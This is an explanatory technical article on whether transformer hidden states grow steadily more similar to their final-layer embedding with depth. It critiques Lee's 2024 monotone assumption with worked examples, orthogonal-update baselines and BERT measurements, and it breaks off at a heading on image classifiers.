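# Does the cosine similarity between intermediate and final-layer transformer embeddings rise monotonically with depth?

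## The claim and how it is measured

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many image classifiers. It cuts its input into small pieces, represents each piece as a long list of numbers, and revises these lists in a fixed series of steps called layers. The lists from the last layer determine the prediction. One claim about the earlier lists is that each layer turns them closer to the direction they will have at the end.

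If the claim holds, an engineer could take an answer from a middle layer and stop early, or find the layers that barely change the embeddings and remove them. Minhyeok Lee, who stated the claim as a formal assumption in a 2024 paper in *Fractal and Fractional*, had uses like these in mind and reported measurements on two models that agreed with it. But the claim has several versions, some much easier to satisfy than others, and it is easy to measure a related quantity by mistake.

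### From a token to a prediction

A transformer processes its input as tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and patches of the picture in an image model. A language model stores a vector, a list of d numbers, for every token in its vocabulary, and starts by looking up the vectors for the tokens in its input. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096. Each vector has a length and a direction in d-dimensional space.

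*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what each layer does to these vectors. For each token, an attention block assigns weights to the tokens in view (in a text generator, the token itself and those before it) and uses the weights to mix information from their vectors into that token's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector after layer l is its hidden state at layer l, written h(l). The starting vector is h(0), and the vector after the last layer, L, is h(L).

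The word "embedding" is used in different ways. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that people often use it for a token's vectors at all layers. Lee does too, defining a token's embedding at layer i as the hidden state h(i). Because attention mixes in context, the same word has a different hidden state in every sentence.

Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to the vector, and this adding is the residual connection:

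h(l) = h(l−1) + u(l)

Here u(l) is everything that layer l adds. Applying the formula repeatedly, from the bottom up, gives

h(L) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(L)

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the same sum as a formal proposition. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

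The last step turns h(L) into a prediction. The unembedding matrix has one vector for each vocabulary item (or for each class, in a classifier). The model scores each item by taking the dot product of h(L) with that item's vector, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. A score is high when h(L) is long and points along the item's vector, so the prediction depends heavily on the direction of h(L).

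One complication remains, and it causes trouble later. Transformers also normalise their vectors to keep training stable. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Where this happens differs between designs, and Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set the two main ones side by side. With f for an attention block or a feed-forward network and LN for the normalisation, they are:

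- post-norm: h becomes LN(h + f(h))
- pre-norm: h becomes h + f(LN(h)), with one extra normalisation after the last layer, just before the unembedding

The original transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 language model, are post-norm. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing transformer, points out that the sum above fails in post-norm models because every layer normalises everything accumulated so far. In pre-norm models, now the most common kind, the sum is not normalised until the end. A newer variant, which *Peri-LN* (2025) examines, normalises the input and output of each block but not the sum. Lee's formal definition of a layer is pre-norm, but BERT, one of the two models Lee tested, is post-norm.

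### Cosine similarity

Pre-norm hidden states can grow exponentially over the layers, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes. A plain distance between h(l) and h(L) could therefore reflect mostly a difference in length. Cosine similarity ignores length. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

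A toy transformer has three layers and two-dimensional hidden states, and one of its tokens has the states h(1) = (2, 0), h(2) = (4, 3) and h(3) = (3, 4). Cosine similarity is measured against the final state, h(3), which has length 5.

- Layer 1: the dot product is 2×3 + 0×4 = 6 and the lengths are 2 and 5, so the cosine is 6/10 = 0.6.
- Layer 2: the dot product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24 and the lengths are 5 and 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96.
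- Layer 3: the dot product is 25, the lengths are again 5 and 5, and the cosine is 1.

This token's cosine similarity to the final layer rises from 0.6 to 0.96 to 1. Doubling h(1) to (4, 0) would leave its cosine at 0.6.

### Lee's assumption

Lee's Assumption 1, headed "Semantic refinement in transformer layers", concerns any input sentence, any token position in it, and any two layers i and j of a well-trained transformer with i before j. It states that the cosine with layer L is no larger at i than at j:

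cos(h(i), h(L)) ≤ cos(h(j), h(L)) whenever i < j

Lee assumes this monotone claim without deriving it, conceding that a formal proof for all models and inputs "may be intractable". The paper's later results, including the statement that average similarity never drops from one layer to the next, depend on this assumption.

Lee gives three reasons for believing the claim. First, attention and the feed-forward network bring in context and build progressively more abstract representations, so each layer should refine what it receives. Second, training minimises a loss that depends on the output of the final layer, and Lee argues that this indirectly guides the intermediate layers towards vectors that serve the final prediction. Third, the residual connection lets later layers keep or refine what earlier ones produced.

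Lee allows that the assumption might apply only occasionally in specific cases or poorly trained models. A defender can therefore attribute any counterexample to poor training unless somebody defines "well-trained" beforehand.

### Versions of the claim

As written, Assumption 1 covers every token in every sentence, so a single token whose similarity dips once violates it. Lee measures an average over tokens and sentences, which can rise while the similarity of individual tokens falls. If one token goes from 0.2 to 0.6 across a layer and another goes from 0.8 to 0.7, the mean climbs from 0.5 to 0.65. A rising average curve is therefore good evidence that similarity rises on average, but rather weak evidence for Assumption 1.

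The same gap appears in Jiang, Zhou and Zhu's *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024). They prove that, for each sample, similarity to any later layer strictly increases as the layers get closer. The proof assumes an idealised path for hidden states through a trained network, and they warn that in practice some samples may not show a strictly monotonic increase. Their plots average over samples and follow only the token whose vector feeds the prediction (in an image classifier, a special class token), whereas Lee averages over all positions.

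A monotonic rise is also not necessarily gradual. A 12-layer model whose similarity stayed at 0.1 through layer 11 and then jumped to 1 would satisfy the monotone claim, while one that climbed in even steps but dropped by 0.02 at layer 7 would violate it. Neither pattern is enough to show that the model is refining its answer, because cosine similarity alone doesn't show what the model would predict from h(l). *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about hidden states that change smoothly from layer to layer: "Smoothness alone does not show that updates are useful." The paper tests the predictions separately.

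The measurement also depends on which vector counts as the final one. In a pre-norm model, h(L) can be taken before or after the final normalisation. These two vectors generally point in different directions because the normalisation subtracts the mean, scales each coordinate by its own learned factor and adds an offset. It also divides by the standard deviation, but that does not change the direction.

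Researchers can easily mix raw and normalised hidden states without noticing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) notes that the Llama and Qwen2 code in Hugging Face, the software library that many of these studies use, returns the hidden states for layers 1 to L−1 before any normalisation but the last one after the final normalisation. Comparing these states directly mixes the effect of the normalisation with that of the last layer in the step from L−1 to L. Normalising both sides avoids the mismatch. *OrthoRank* (2025), which proposes processing only selected tokens to save computation, compares normalised hidden states at every pair of layers.

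Centring, or subtracting the average hidden state, matters at least as much. Hidden states often share a large common component, which makes any two of them look similar whatever else they contain. Suppose the average hidden state over many inputs is (10, 0) at both a middle layer and the last, and one token has (10, 1) at the middle layer and (10, −1) at the last. The raw cosine is 0.98. Subtracting the average from each vector gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Jiang and colleagues first subtract each layer's mean over all samples, but Lee's formula uses the raw vectors, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

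### The value at the last layer

At the final layer L, the formula compares h(L) with itself, and the cosine of any non-zero vector with itself is 1. This is true even of an untrained network or a list of random vectors, so a final value of 1.0 is not evidence of convergence. Because no cosine exceeds 1, the last step can never be a fall, and its size shows only how far below 1 the similarity was at layer L−1. Lee nonetheless cites the fact that DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, reaches the same final similarity as BERT as a sign that compression preserves the convergence, but any two models would reach the same value. The informative part of the curve is its shape from layer 0 to layer L−1.

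### Quantities that look alike

A square grid can show the cosine between a token's hidden states at every pair of layers. Jiang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both draw such grids, with averages in the cells. Similarity to the final layer, L, is the last row. Adjacent-layer similarity, the cosine between h(l) and h(l+1), is the band of cells just beside the diagonal. The row and the band share only the cell for layers L−1 and L, and their other values can follow completely different patterns.

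In the toy transformer, the adjacent-layer similarities are 0.8 and 0.96, and similarity to the final layer also rises. In a second example, four hidden states lie in a plane at angles of 30°, 50°, 30° and 0° from the final direction. Each step turns the vector by only 20° or 30°, so the adjacent-layer similarities are high, at 0.94, 0.94 and 0.87. But similarity to the final layer goes 0.87, 0.64, 0.87, 1, so the monotone claim fails at the second state. Adjacent-layer similarity measures only the size of each turn, so it can be high even when a turn moves the state away from the final direction.

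Papers also report adjacent-layer similarity as a displacement, which falls as similarity rises. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (Shibata, Yano and colleagues, 2026) uses (1 − cos(h(l−1), h(l)))/2, which is 0 when a layer leaves the hidden state's direction unchanged and 1 when it reverses it. A displacement of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.8.

Zhong and colleagues add a measure closer to the monotone claim, the cosine between a layer's update, h(l+1) − h(l), and the remaining difference from the final state, h(L) − h(l). A positive value means that the layer moves the vector towards its final state. Cosine similarity to the final layer can still fall when this value is positive, because part of the remaining difference may be in length. For example, if h(l) is (1, 1), the final state is (6, 6) and the layer adds (1, 0), the update's cosine is 0.71,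 but similarity to the final layer drops from 1 to 0.95.

Another family of measures stays within a single layer and compares different tokens or different inputs. Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and How to Make Them Go Deep*, study the average cosine over all pairs of the n tokens in a sequence:

t = 2/(n² − n) × the sum of cos(x(i), x(j)) over all pairs i < j

Here x(i) is the hidden state of the i-th token, and all the vectors come from the same layer. In randomly initialised versions of BERT and the related model ALBERT, extended to 100 layers, they found that this average rises to 1 with depth. The tokens become indistinguishable, which is a defect.

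A plot of that climb looks much like a plot of Lee's claim, but it shows a different quantity. If all tokens shared one vector at every layer, and that vector turned by 90° only in the last layer, the similarity between tokens would always be 1, but their similarity to the final layer would be 0 until then.

Results within this family depend heavily on which vectors are paired. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares hidden states from different prompts and finds an average cosine of around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and around 0.8 in Pythia, with little change over depth. It contrasts this with earlier work that compared tokens of the same prompt in Llama and found a rise. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) pairs versions of the same question in different languages. None of these comparisons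 measures whether a token approaches its own final-layer direction.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares layers using a whole set of inputs at once. It measures whether inputs that are close together at one layer are also close together at another, and its value stays the same if the same rotation is applied to all of a layer's vectors. Such a rotation can change the cosine similarity to the final layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the two measures followed the same trend in an image transformer. They attribute this to the residual connections, which they think leave little rotation between layers.

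## What mathematics implies about the similarity

A layer's update can change both the length of a token's hidden state and its component along the direction of the final-layer embedding. The cosine similarity is that component divided by the length, so whether it rises depends on how both change.

### When one layer raises the similarity

Let h be the hidden state before a layer and u the layer's update. Let e be the final direction, which is h(L) divided by its own length. The similarity is (h · e)/‖h‖ before the layer and (h · e + u · e)/‖h + u‖ after it. Requiring the new value to exceed the old one and rearranging gives

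u · e > (h · e) × (‖h + u‖/‖h‖ − 1)

The left side is the update's component along the final direction. The right side is the state's existing component along that direction, multiplied by the fractional increase in the state's length. If the similarity is positive and a layer makes the state 30% longer, the similarity rises only if the layer also increases the state's component along the final direction by more than 30%.

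For example, let the final direction be (1, 0) and the current state (3, 4), which has length 5 and similarity 0.6. The update (2, 8) points partly towards the final direction and produces the state (5, 12). The component along the final direction grows from 3 to 5, but the length grows from 5 to 13, so the similarity falls to 0.38. The update (−1, −4) points partly away from the final direction and produces the state (2, 0). The similarity rises to 1 because the update removes the component perpendicular to the final direction.

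If the update is at right angles (orthogonal) to the state, the condition depends only on r, the length of the update divided by the length of the state:

cos(u, e) > cos(h, e) × (√(1 + r²) − 1)/r

To avoid lowering the similarity, an update a fifth as long as the state needs a cosine with the final direction of only about a tenth of the state's cosine with that direction, while an update ten times as long as the state needs about nine tenths. Small updates therefore meet this condition easily, but a very large one lowers the similarity unless it points almost as close to the final direction as the state does.

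Real updates are close to this orthogonal case. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compared each layer's update with the state it is added to in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, over 16 million tokens of text. The two were nearly orthogonal at every depth, though least so in the last phase, which covers about a fifth of the layers on average. The measurement averages the absolute value of the cosine, so it cannot distinguish updates that strengthen the state from updates that partly cancel it.

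However, the similarity can fall even if every update is orthogonal to the current state. On the path (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), the updates are (0, 1) and (1, −1), and each is orthogonal to the state it is added to. The similarity to the final state falls from 1 to 0.71 and then returns to 1.

### Rising similarity without refinement

A stronger condition does guarantee a rise. Suppose that the starting vector and all the updates are orthogonal to one another. No layer then reinforces or corrects anything that an earlier layer wrote, and the final direction is simply wherever the sum ends up. The final state is h(l) plus the updates of the later layers, which are all orthogonal to h(l), so the dot product of h(l) and h(L) is ‖h(l)‖². Dividing by both lengths gives

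cos(h(l), h(L)) = ‖h(l)‖/‖h(L)‖

By Pythagoras's theorem every update makes the state longer. The similarity therefore rises at every layer, for every token.

With 16 mutually orthogonal updates of equal length and a starting vector of zero, the similarity after l layers is √(l/16). It is 0.25 after one layer, 0.5 after four, 0.75 after nine and 1 after sixteen. The similarity rises steadily, as it might if the model were gradually refining its answer, even though no layer refines the result of earlier layers.

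Random updates come close to this baseline, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/64 in size. An untrained transformer, with its random weights, should therefore show a rising curve too. If its updates also have equal lengths and the starting vector is short, a 32-layer model should reach a similarity of about 0.5 at layer 8 and 0.71 at layer 16. Two papers support the assumption of equal lengths. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that attention and feed-forward blocks in an untrained pre-norm model produce outputs of the same expected length, because each block normalises its input. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) reports evenly sized steps in randomly initialised language models.

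Training changes the lengths of the hidden states. Aubry and colleagues studied more than 30 trained models, and in most of them the length grew roughly exponentially with depth. Under the orthogonal baseline, that growth produces a different similarity curve, which stays low for most of the network and climbs steeply near the end. If the length doubles over each quarter of the layers, the similarity is 0.13 a quarter of the way through, 0.25 halfway and 0.5 at three quarters.

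The baseline can produce a final-layer jump, in which the embedding turns much more at the last layer than at the middle ones. For example, fifteen orthogonal updates of length 1 followed by one of length 10 give a similarity of 0.36 at layer 15 and 1 at layer 16. This pattern is plausible, since Lombardo and colleagues found that updates grew with depth, with a sharp acceleration of up to tenfold in the last phase.

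Post-norm models such as BERT need a separate calculation because normalisation resets the state's length after each block. If we simplify by assuming that normalisation only rescales the state, and that every layer adds an update half as long as the state and orthogonal to everything before it, then each layer multiplies the similarity to the final layer by √1.25, or about 1.12. The similarity is then 0.51 six layers before the end and 0.89 one layer before the end, so the rise does not depend on the state growing longer.

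Subtracting the average hidden state, as Jiang and colleagues do, doesn't remove the baseline either. In a pre-norm model, a centred state is the sum of a centred starting vector and centred updates, which can also be orthogonal to one another.

Lee's third argument for the monotone claim was that residual connections let later layers preserve what earlier ones produced. The baseline supports a version of this, because h(L) is a sum that includes h(l), which tends to make the two similar. But the same reasoning applies to a network of random layers, so the rise it explains is not evidence of refinement.

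There is a simple way to measure how far a real model departs from the baseline. Let R be the sum of all updates after layer l. When the hidden states are plain sums,

cos(h(l), h(L)) = ‖h(l)‖/‖h(L)‖ + (h(l) · R)/(‖h(l)‖ ‖h(L)‖)

The last term is zero in the orthogonal case, positive if the later layers on balance reinforce h(l), and negative if they cancel part of it. Reporting the ratio of lengths alongside the cosine would show how much of the curve comes from accumulation alone. The cosine curve by itself cannot show this, because with suitable update lengths the orthogonal baseline can match any rising curve that starts above zero.

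In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) use a single number, effective depth, to summarize how similarity between layers decays with distance. For a model with L layers and mutually orthogonal updates, it equals 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they tested fell below this baseline. They attribute the gap largely to correlated updates, after ruling out the persistent starting vector and the unequal sizes of updates.

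Positive correlation makes layers more alike on average, but it does not guarantee that similarity to the final layer rises monotonically with depth. Suppose the first state is (2, 2) and the next two layers add (0, 3) and (3, 0). No two of these vectors have a negative dot product. The states are (2, 2), (2, 5) and (5, 5), and their cosine similarities to the final state are 1, 0.92 and 1. The similarity dips because one layer increases only the second coordinate, and the matching increase in the first coordinate comes a layer later.

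### The theorem about straight paths

Theorem 2.1 of Jiang and colleagues, applied to the last layer, implies that cosine similarity to the final-layer embedding strictly increases with depth. The proof depends on an assumption about the path that hidden states take.

The assumption comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Think of the hidden states of all inputs at one layer as a cloud of points. The network moves the cloud from its starting shape to its final shape. The optimal transport map matches each starting point with a destination so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, and that minimum defines the Wasserstein distance between the two clouds. The shortest path between the clouds under this distance is a geodesic. Along it, every point travels to its destination in a straight line at constant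 speed. Jiang and colleagues assume that a transformer has learned this geodesic by the end of training, provided that training used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each token's hidden state then follows

h(l) = (1 − l/L) h(0) + (l/L) h(L)

A short argument shows that similarity to the final layer rises along such a line. Let x = l/L, and split h(0) into a component q along the final direction and a perpendicular part of length p. At position x, the component along the final direction is (1 − x)q + x‖h(L)‖ and the perpendicular length is (1 − x)p. The cotangent of the angle between h(l) and h(L) is the ratio of these two:

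cot(angle) = q/p + (‖h(L)‖/p) × x/(1 − x)

Since x/(1 − x) grows with x, so does the cotangent, which means the angle shrinks and the cosine rises. This holds for vectors of any length, as long as p > 0. If h(0) points along the final direction, the similarity is 1 throughout, so the strict inequality fails.

The published proof takes a longer route through calculus. It assumes that h(0) and h(L) both have length 1, which is an awkward restriction for models whose states grow exponentially, although the cotangent argument shows that it is unnecessary. Let c be their inner product and D the length of the state at position x. The printed derivative of D is (2x − 1)(1 − x)/D. It should be (2x − 1)(1 − c)/D. The quadratic that the proof goes on to examine, 2cx² − (1 + 3c)x + (1 + c), does not follow from either expression. With the correct derivative, most terms cancel and the slope of the similarity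 is

(1 − c²)(1 − x)/D³

This is positive for every x below 1, as long as the two end vectors are neither parallel nor opposite, so the theorem holds despite the error. With added assumptions about the final classifier, Jiang and colleagues also use the theorem to derive a second one about predicted probabilities.

The cotangent argument also shows that the similarity rises monotonically as long as the state stays on the line and keeps moving forwards, even if its speed varies. Speed affects only whether the rise is gradual. The table compares two orthogonal baselines with a straight path between orthogonal vectors of equal length.

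| Path | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal updates of equal length | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Orthogonal updates, state's length doubling each quarter | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 |

All three similarities rise, and two of them are equal at the halfway point. A plot of rising similarity is therefore consistent with both the theorem's assumption and layers that are unrelated to one another.

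### Whether transformers follow straight paths

Jiang and colleagues treat the geodesic as a proven tendency of residual networks trained with weight decay, citing *A Mathematical Principle of Deep Learning* (Gai and Zhang, 2021). But Gai and Zhang derive an inequality, in which the squared weights of a residual network with two weight matrices per block limit how long its updates can be. Weight decay lowers this limit by keeping the weights small. Gai and Zhang conclude that weight decay draws the network towards the geodesic, because the geodesic has the smallest total of squared update lengths among all routes between two fixed clouds.

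Lowering an upper limit on a quantity doesn't force the quantity to its minimum, though. Gai and Zhang acknowledge that the network's map cannot be exactly the optimal one, because training also has to reduce the prediction loss. They add that if the paths were perfectly straight, a single residual block could solve the problem, which "hardly ever happens in reality".

Attention raises a further difficulty, because a transport map gives each starting point one destination, but in a language model the same word starts from the same vector in every sentence and ends in different places depending on context. The class token of an image transformer is an extreme case, since it starts from the same learned vector for every picture. Class tokens could still move in straight lines from that vector, although a map could not describe them, but measurements by Jiang and colleagues count against this.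 They subtract each layer's mean before taking the cosine, so if every class token moved in a straight line from a common starting vector, its centred state at layer l would be l/L times its centred final state, and the similarity would be 1 at every layer after the start. They found instead that states from widely separated layers were almost orthogonal. The straight path could at best begin later, after the first layer has brought in information from the picture.

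Jiang and colleagues concede that a practical network may not satisfy the geodesic assumption exactly. Researchers have measured how straight real paths are, which determines how far a network departs from the assumption.

Gai and Zhang's line-shape score measures how straight the path is. It rescales every step to length 1, then divides the number of steps by the straight-line distance between the ends of the rescaled path. A perfectly straight path scores 1, while a path of mutually orthogonal steps scores the square root of the number of steps. Without rescaling, one very long step can make a crooked path look straight. In their networks without residual connections, under strong weight decay, the last step could make up 64% to 98% of the path's length.

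In these experiments, which did not include transformers, the residual networks followed straighter paths than orthogonal steps would produce. Lower scores mean straighter paths. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a five-block network scored 1.12, against 2.24 for orthogonal steps. On the harder CIFAR image datasets, ten-block networks scored about 2.2, against 3.16 for orthogonal steps. Comparable networks without residual connections scored about 6.1 on CIFAR, so their steps partly cancelled one another.

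Aubry and colleagues applied the same score to large language models, using 1,200 prompts. It averaged 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for randomly initialised ones. The untrained value fits the orthogonal baseline well, since orthogonal steps would score 6.54 in a model of about 43 layers, a plausible average depth for models of this kind. Training brought the paths closer to a line, and Aubry and colleagues describe the result as a considerable degree of linearity. But 4.25 is still nearer to the orthogonal value than to 1, the score of a straight path. In a 43-layer model, it would correspond to an average cosine of only about 0.03 between pairs of updates, whereas a straight path requires a cosine of 1. The 0.03 figure is rough because the scores average over models of different depths.

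The path may be straighter across some layers than it is overall. *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point*, which proposes a rule for stopping a model's computation early, reports that updates in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters are large and volatile at first, then undergo a sharp transition and become small and aligned with one another. Lombardo and colleagues instead report that updates grow. The findings may differ because the early-stopping rule uses a normalised update size and the two studies use different models. If later updates do point the same way, the theorem's reasoning applies approximately to that part of the network.

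A straight path is sufficient for the similarity to rise monotonically, but not necessary. In the orthogonal baseline, the similarity rises along a path that turns at every step. Measurements of curved paths therefore don't refute the monotone claim, but they do undermine Theorem 2.1 as an explanation of the rise in large language models.

### Why Lee's theorem cannot support the assumption

Theorem 3 is the main mathematical result of Lee's *Fractal Self-Similarity in Semantic Convergence* (2024), according to its abstract. The theorem states that a monotonically increasing function of the layer number is a lower bound on the gain at each layer, which is the increase in average similarity from that layer to the next.

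Like Lee's other results, the theorem depends on Assumption 1. From this assumption, Lee derives in Lemma 1 that the average similarity never falls, restates this in Lemma 2 as nonnegative gains, and gives a lower bound on those gains in Theorem 3. Lee lists the reliance on Assumption 1 among the framework's limitations. The theorem therefore provides no evidence that similarity rises beyond the assumption itself.

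The theorem also adds very little to the assumption. If the bounding function may be negative, such a function exists for any model, including one whose similarity falls at every other layer, because there are finitely many gains and a function can stay below the smallest. If the function can't be negative, every gain must be zero or more, which is Assumption 1 averaged over tokens.

Lee fitted the function to data, and the result doesn't behave like a lower bound. For DistilBERT, the fitted value is 0.1547 at every layer, which is the average gain per layer as the model's average similarity rises from 0.0717 to 1 over six layers (0.9283 / 6). Since one layer gained 0.4143, at least one other must have gained less than the supposed minimum.

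### What the training loss leaves open

Lee's second argument, that the loss at the final layer indirectly guides the intermediate ones, does not depend on the theorem. The loss does influence every layer, because training adjusts all the weights together, but its influence on an early layer passes through the later ones. Training changes h(l) so that the layers after it can produce a better h(L), which does not require h(l) to resemble h(L).

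In a standard transformer the loss depends only on the final states. Two networks that produce the same final states therefore have the same loss, whatever their intermediate states look like. One layer can write a large vector and a later layer can erase it, with no effect on the loss. Here is a path with four layers and three coordinates:

- Layer 1: (1, 0, 0), similarity 0.71
- Layer 2: (1, 0, 10), similarity 0.07
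- Layer 3: (2, 1, 10), similarity 0.21
- Layer 4: (2, 2, 0), similarity 1

Layer 2 adds 10 to the third coordinate. This makes the state about ten times longer and adds nothing along the final direction, so by the one-step condition the similarity must fall. Layer 3 adds (1, 1, 0), which points along the final direction, but the similarity rises by only 0.14 because the third coordinate still accounts for most of the state's length. Layer 4 adds (0, 1, −10), and the similarity rises to 1, mostly because this removes the 10.

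Without the third coordinate, the similarities would be 0.71, 0.71, 0.95 and 1. The similarity never falls for the part of the state that remains at the final layer, but it drops substantially at some point for the full vector. Both versions have the same final state, so they would receive the same loss.

A network could benefit from such a detour. Attention in layer 3 might use the third coordinate to decide which tokens to draw on, after which the value would no longer be needed. If it remained, the final normalisation would divide the whole state by a much larger number, weakening the scores that depend on the other coordinates. Erasing the value would then improve the prediction, so training could favour erasing it and would not penalise the detour itself.

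Weight decay does penalize detours, since writing and erasing both require weights. This is the strongest part of Gai and Zhang's case for short paths. The penalty may be small when only one coordinate is involved, because a few large weights can write it. Training also starts from a random network, where the similarity already tends to rise with depth, and some of that pattern may persist. But the benefit of a detour can outweigh both effects, so the similarity need not rise monotonically for every token.

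*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* gives a way to look for such detours, by taking the cosine between a layer's output and the residual stream and treating a negative value as erasure. Trained models do write content and later erase it, most clearly in the very large values that some models give to a few special tokens.

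## Measurements in BERT and in vision transformers

Researchers have to measure whether similarity to the final layer rises in any particular trained network, because mathematics alone doesn't settle it. Lee measured it in two language models, and Jiang and colleagues measured it in image models. Later studies cover larger and newer networks, though several measure a slightly different quantity.

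### Lee's experiment

Lee used pretrained BERT, which has 12 layers, and DistilBERT, which has 6. Both are encoders, which process a whole passage at once and produce a vector for each token instead of generating text. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, so the two models are not independent tests of the claim.

Lee generated the inputs artificially, some by drawing words at random from the vocabulary and others from a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of smaller phrases. The inputs had up to 512 tokens, the most these models accept, and many had more than 256. Lee averaged the raw similarity to the final layer over all tokens and inputs to get one number per layer.

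In BERT, the average cosine similarity to the final layer rose from 0.0886 at layer 0 to 0.900 at layer 11. In DistilBERT, it rose from 0.0717 at layer 0 to 0.884 at layer 5, the layer before the final one. The average increased at every layer in both models, which supports the claim for averages.

Lee reports that the largest increase in similarity, "between the first and second layers", was 0.2576 in BERT and 0.4143 in DistilBERT. Since Lee also calls layer 0 the first layer, this is probably the change that the first transformer layer makes to the starting vectors. If so, the similarity after one layer was 0.35 in BERT and 0.49 in DistilBERT. BERT's last increase was 0.0998, larger than most of the earlier ones.

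The orthogonal-update baseline for post-norm models can explain most of this curve without refinement. With updates half as long as the state, it gives a similarity of 0.29 after layer 1 and 0.89 after layer 11, close to BERT's 0.35 and 0.90. It fits badly only at layer 0, where it gives 0.26 compared with BERT's 0.09.

The random strings and the grammatical sentences gave almost identical results. At layer 11 of BERT, the average was 0.9003 for random strings and 0.9001 for grammatical sentences, and in DistilBERT the two also differed by less than 0.001 at both ends of the curve. Lee concludes that the models capture the semantic content of both kinds of input similarly. But a random string of words has no overall meaning, so getting the same curve for both is weak evidence that the layers are refining the meaning of a sentence. They could still be refining the meanings of individual words,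 which random strings do contain.

Lee also compared frequent and rare words, and the average similarity rose with depth for both groups. Averaged over the layers, similarity was 0.6205 for frequent words and 0.6372 for rare words in BERT, and 0.7483 and 0.7603 in DistilBERT. Lee found the gap statistically significant at every layer, but it is small beside a total rise of about 0.9. Its meaning is also unclear, because Lee counted how often each word occurred in the artificial inputs, so a word that is common in English could count as rare.

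Lee recomputed the averages on resampled sets of sentences, which shows how precisely the experiment estimates the mean. Lee acknowledges that averages may hide differences between tokens and that the results may not hold for models other than these two.

### Checking the fitted lower bound

In DistilBERT, the function Lee fitted as the lower bound in Theorem 3 equals the average step at every layer, so at least one real step is smaller than this bound. In BERT, the fitted value is 0.0738 at most layers and increases slightly at the end.

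BERT's value of 0.0738 is also an average, calculated by dividing the total rise in similarity between layer 0 and layer 11 (0.8115) by the 11 steps. We know the largest step and the last step, so we can find the average of the others by subtraction.

| | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 12 | 6 |
| Largest step | 0.258 | 0.414 |
| Last step | 0.100 | 0.116 |
| Average of the other steps | 0.055 | 0.100 |
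| Fitted "lower bound" | 0.074 at most layers | 0.155 |

A lower bound cannot exceed the smallest step, which cannot exceed the average of the others. Where the smallest step occurs, the bound would therefore have to be at most 0.055 for BERT and 0.100 for DistilBERT. Both fitted values exceed these limits. In DistilBERT, the last step alone refutes the bound.

The fitted values match what isotonic regression would produce. This standard method finds the never-decreasing sequence closest to the data and replaces any run of falling values with their average. Lee's steps mostly shrink with depth, so the method would merge them. BERT's last step is larger than the average of the 11 before it, so it would stay separate and the fit would rise at the end. DistilBERT's last step is smaller than the average of the five before it, so all six would merge into one constant. An isotonic fit passes through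 the middle of the data, so it cannot serve as a lower bound.

The error does not affect the measured similarities, which still rise at every layer on average. But it means that the experiment does not support the rate of convergence that Lee reports.

### Newer text encoders

Many encoders developed since BERT turn a whole text into a single vector for use in search. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) covers 13 such encoders, including the E5 and BGE families, and 18 models built on text generators. At each layer, Jiang, Yang and Tam combined a text's hidden states into one vector and compared these vectors across texts.

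To measure alignment with the final layer, they link every text to its nearest neighbours at each layer, note which texts form connected groups, and calculate how much these groups have in common with the groups at the last layer. A model could score highly even if every vector later rotated by 90°, so the scores do not test whether cosine similarity rises monotonically with depth.

They also described each layer by the main directions along which its vectors vary, and located the depth at which these directions change course most sharply. On average, this was 56% of the way through the network in the encoders, 89% in search models built on text generators, and 78% in the text generators themselves. Finally, they measured the share of a text's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next. In the encoders this share was almost the same in the last third of the network as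 in the first third, but in the other models it was clearly higher in the last third.

These encoders therefore keep changing the positions of texts relative to one another until late in the network. In BERT, by contrast, Lee's steps shrink with depth. The two findings are compatible because a token's direction can change slowly while its nearest neighbours still change.

### An image classifier

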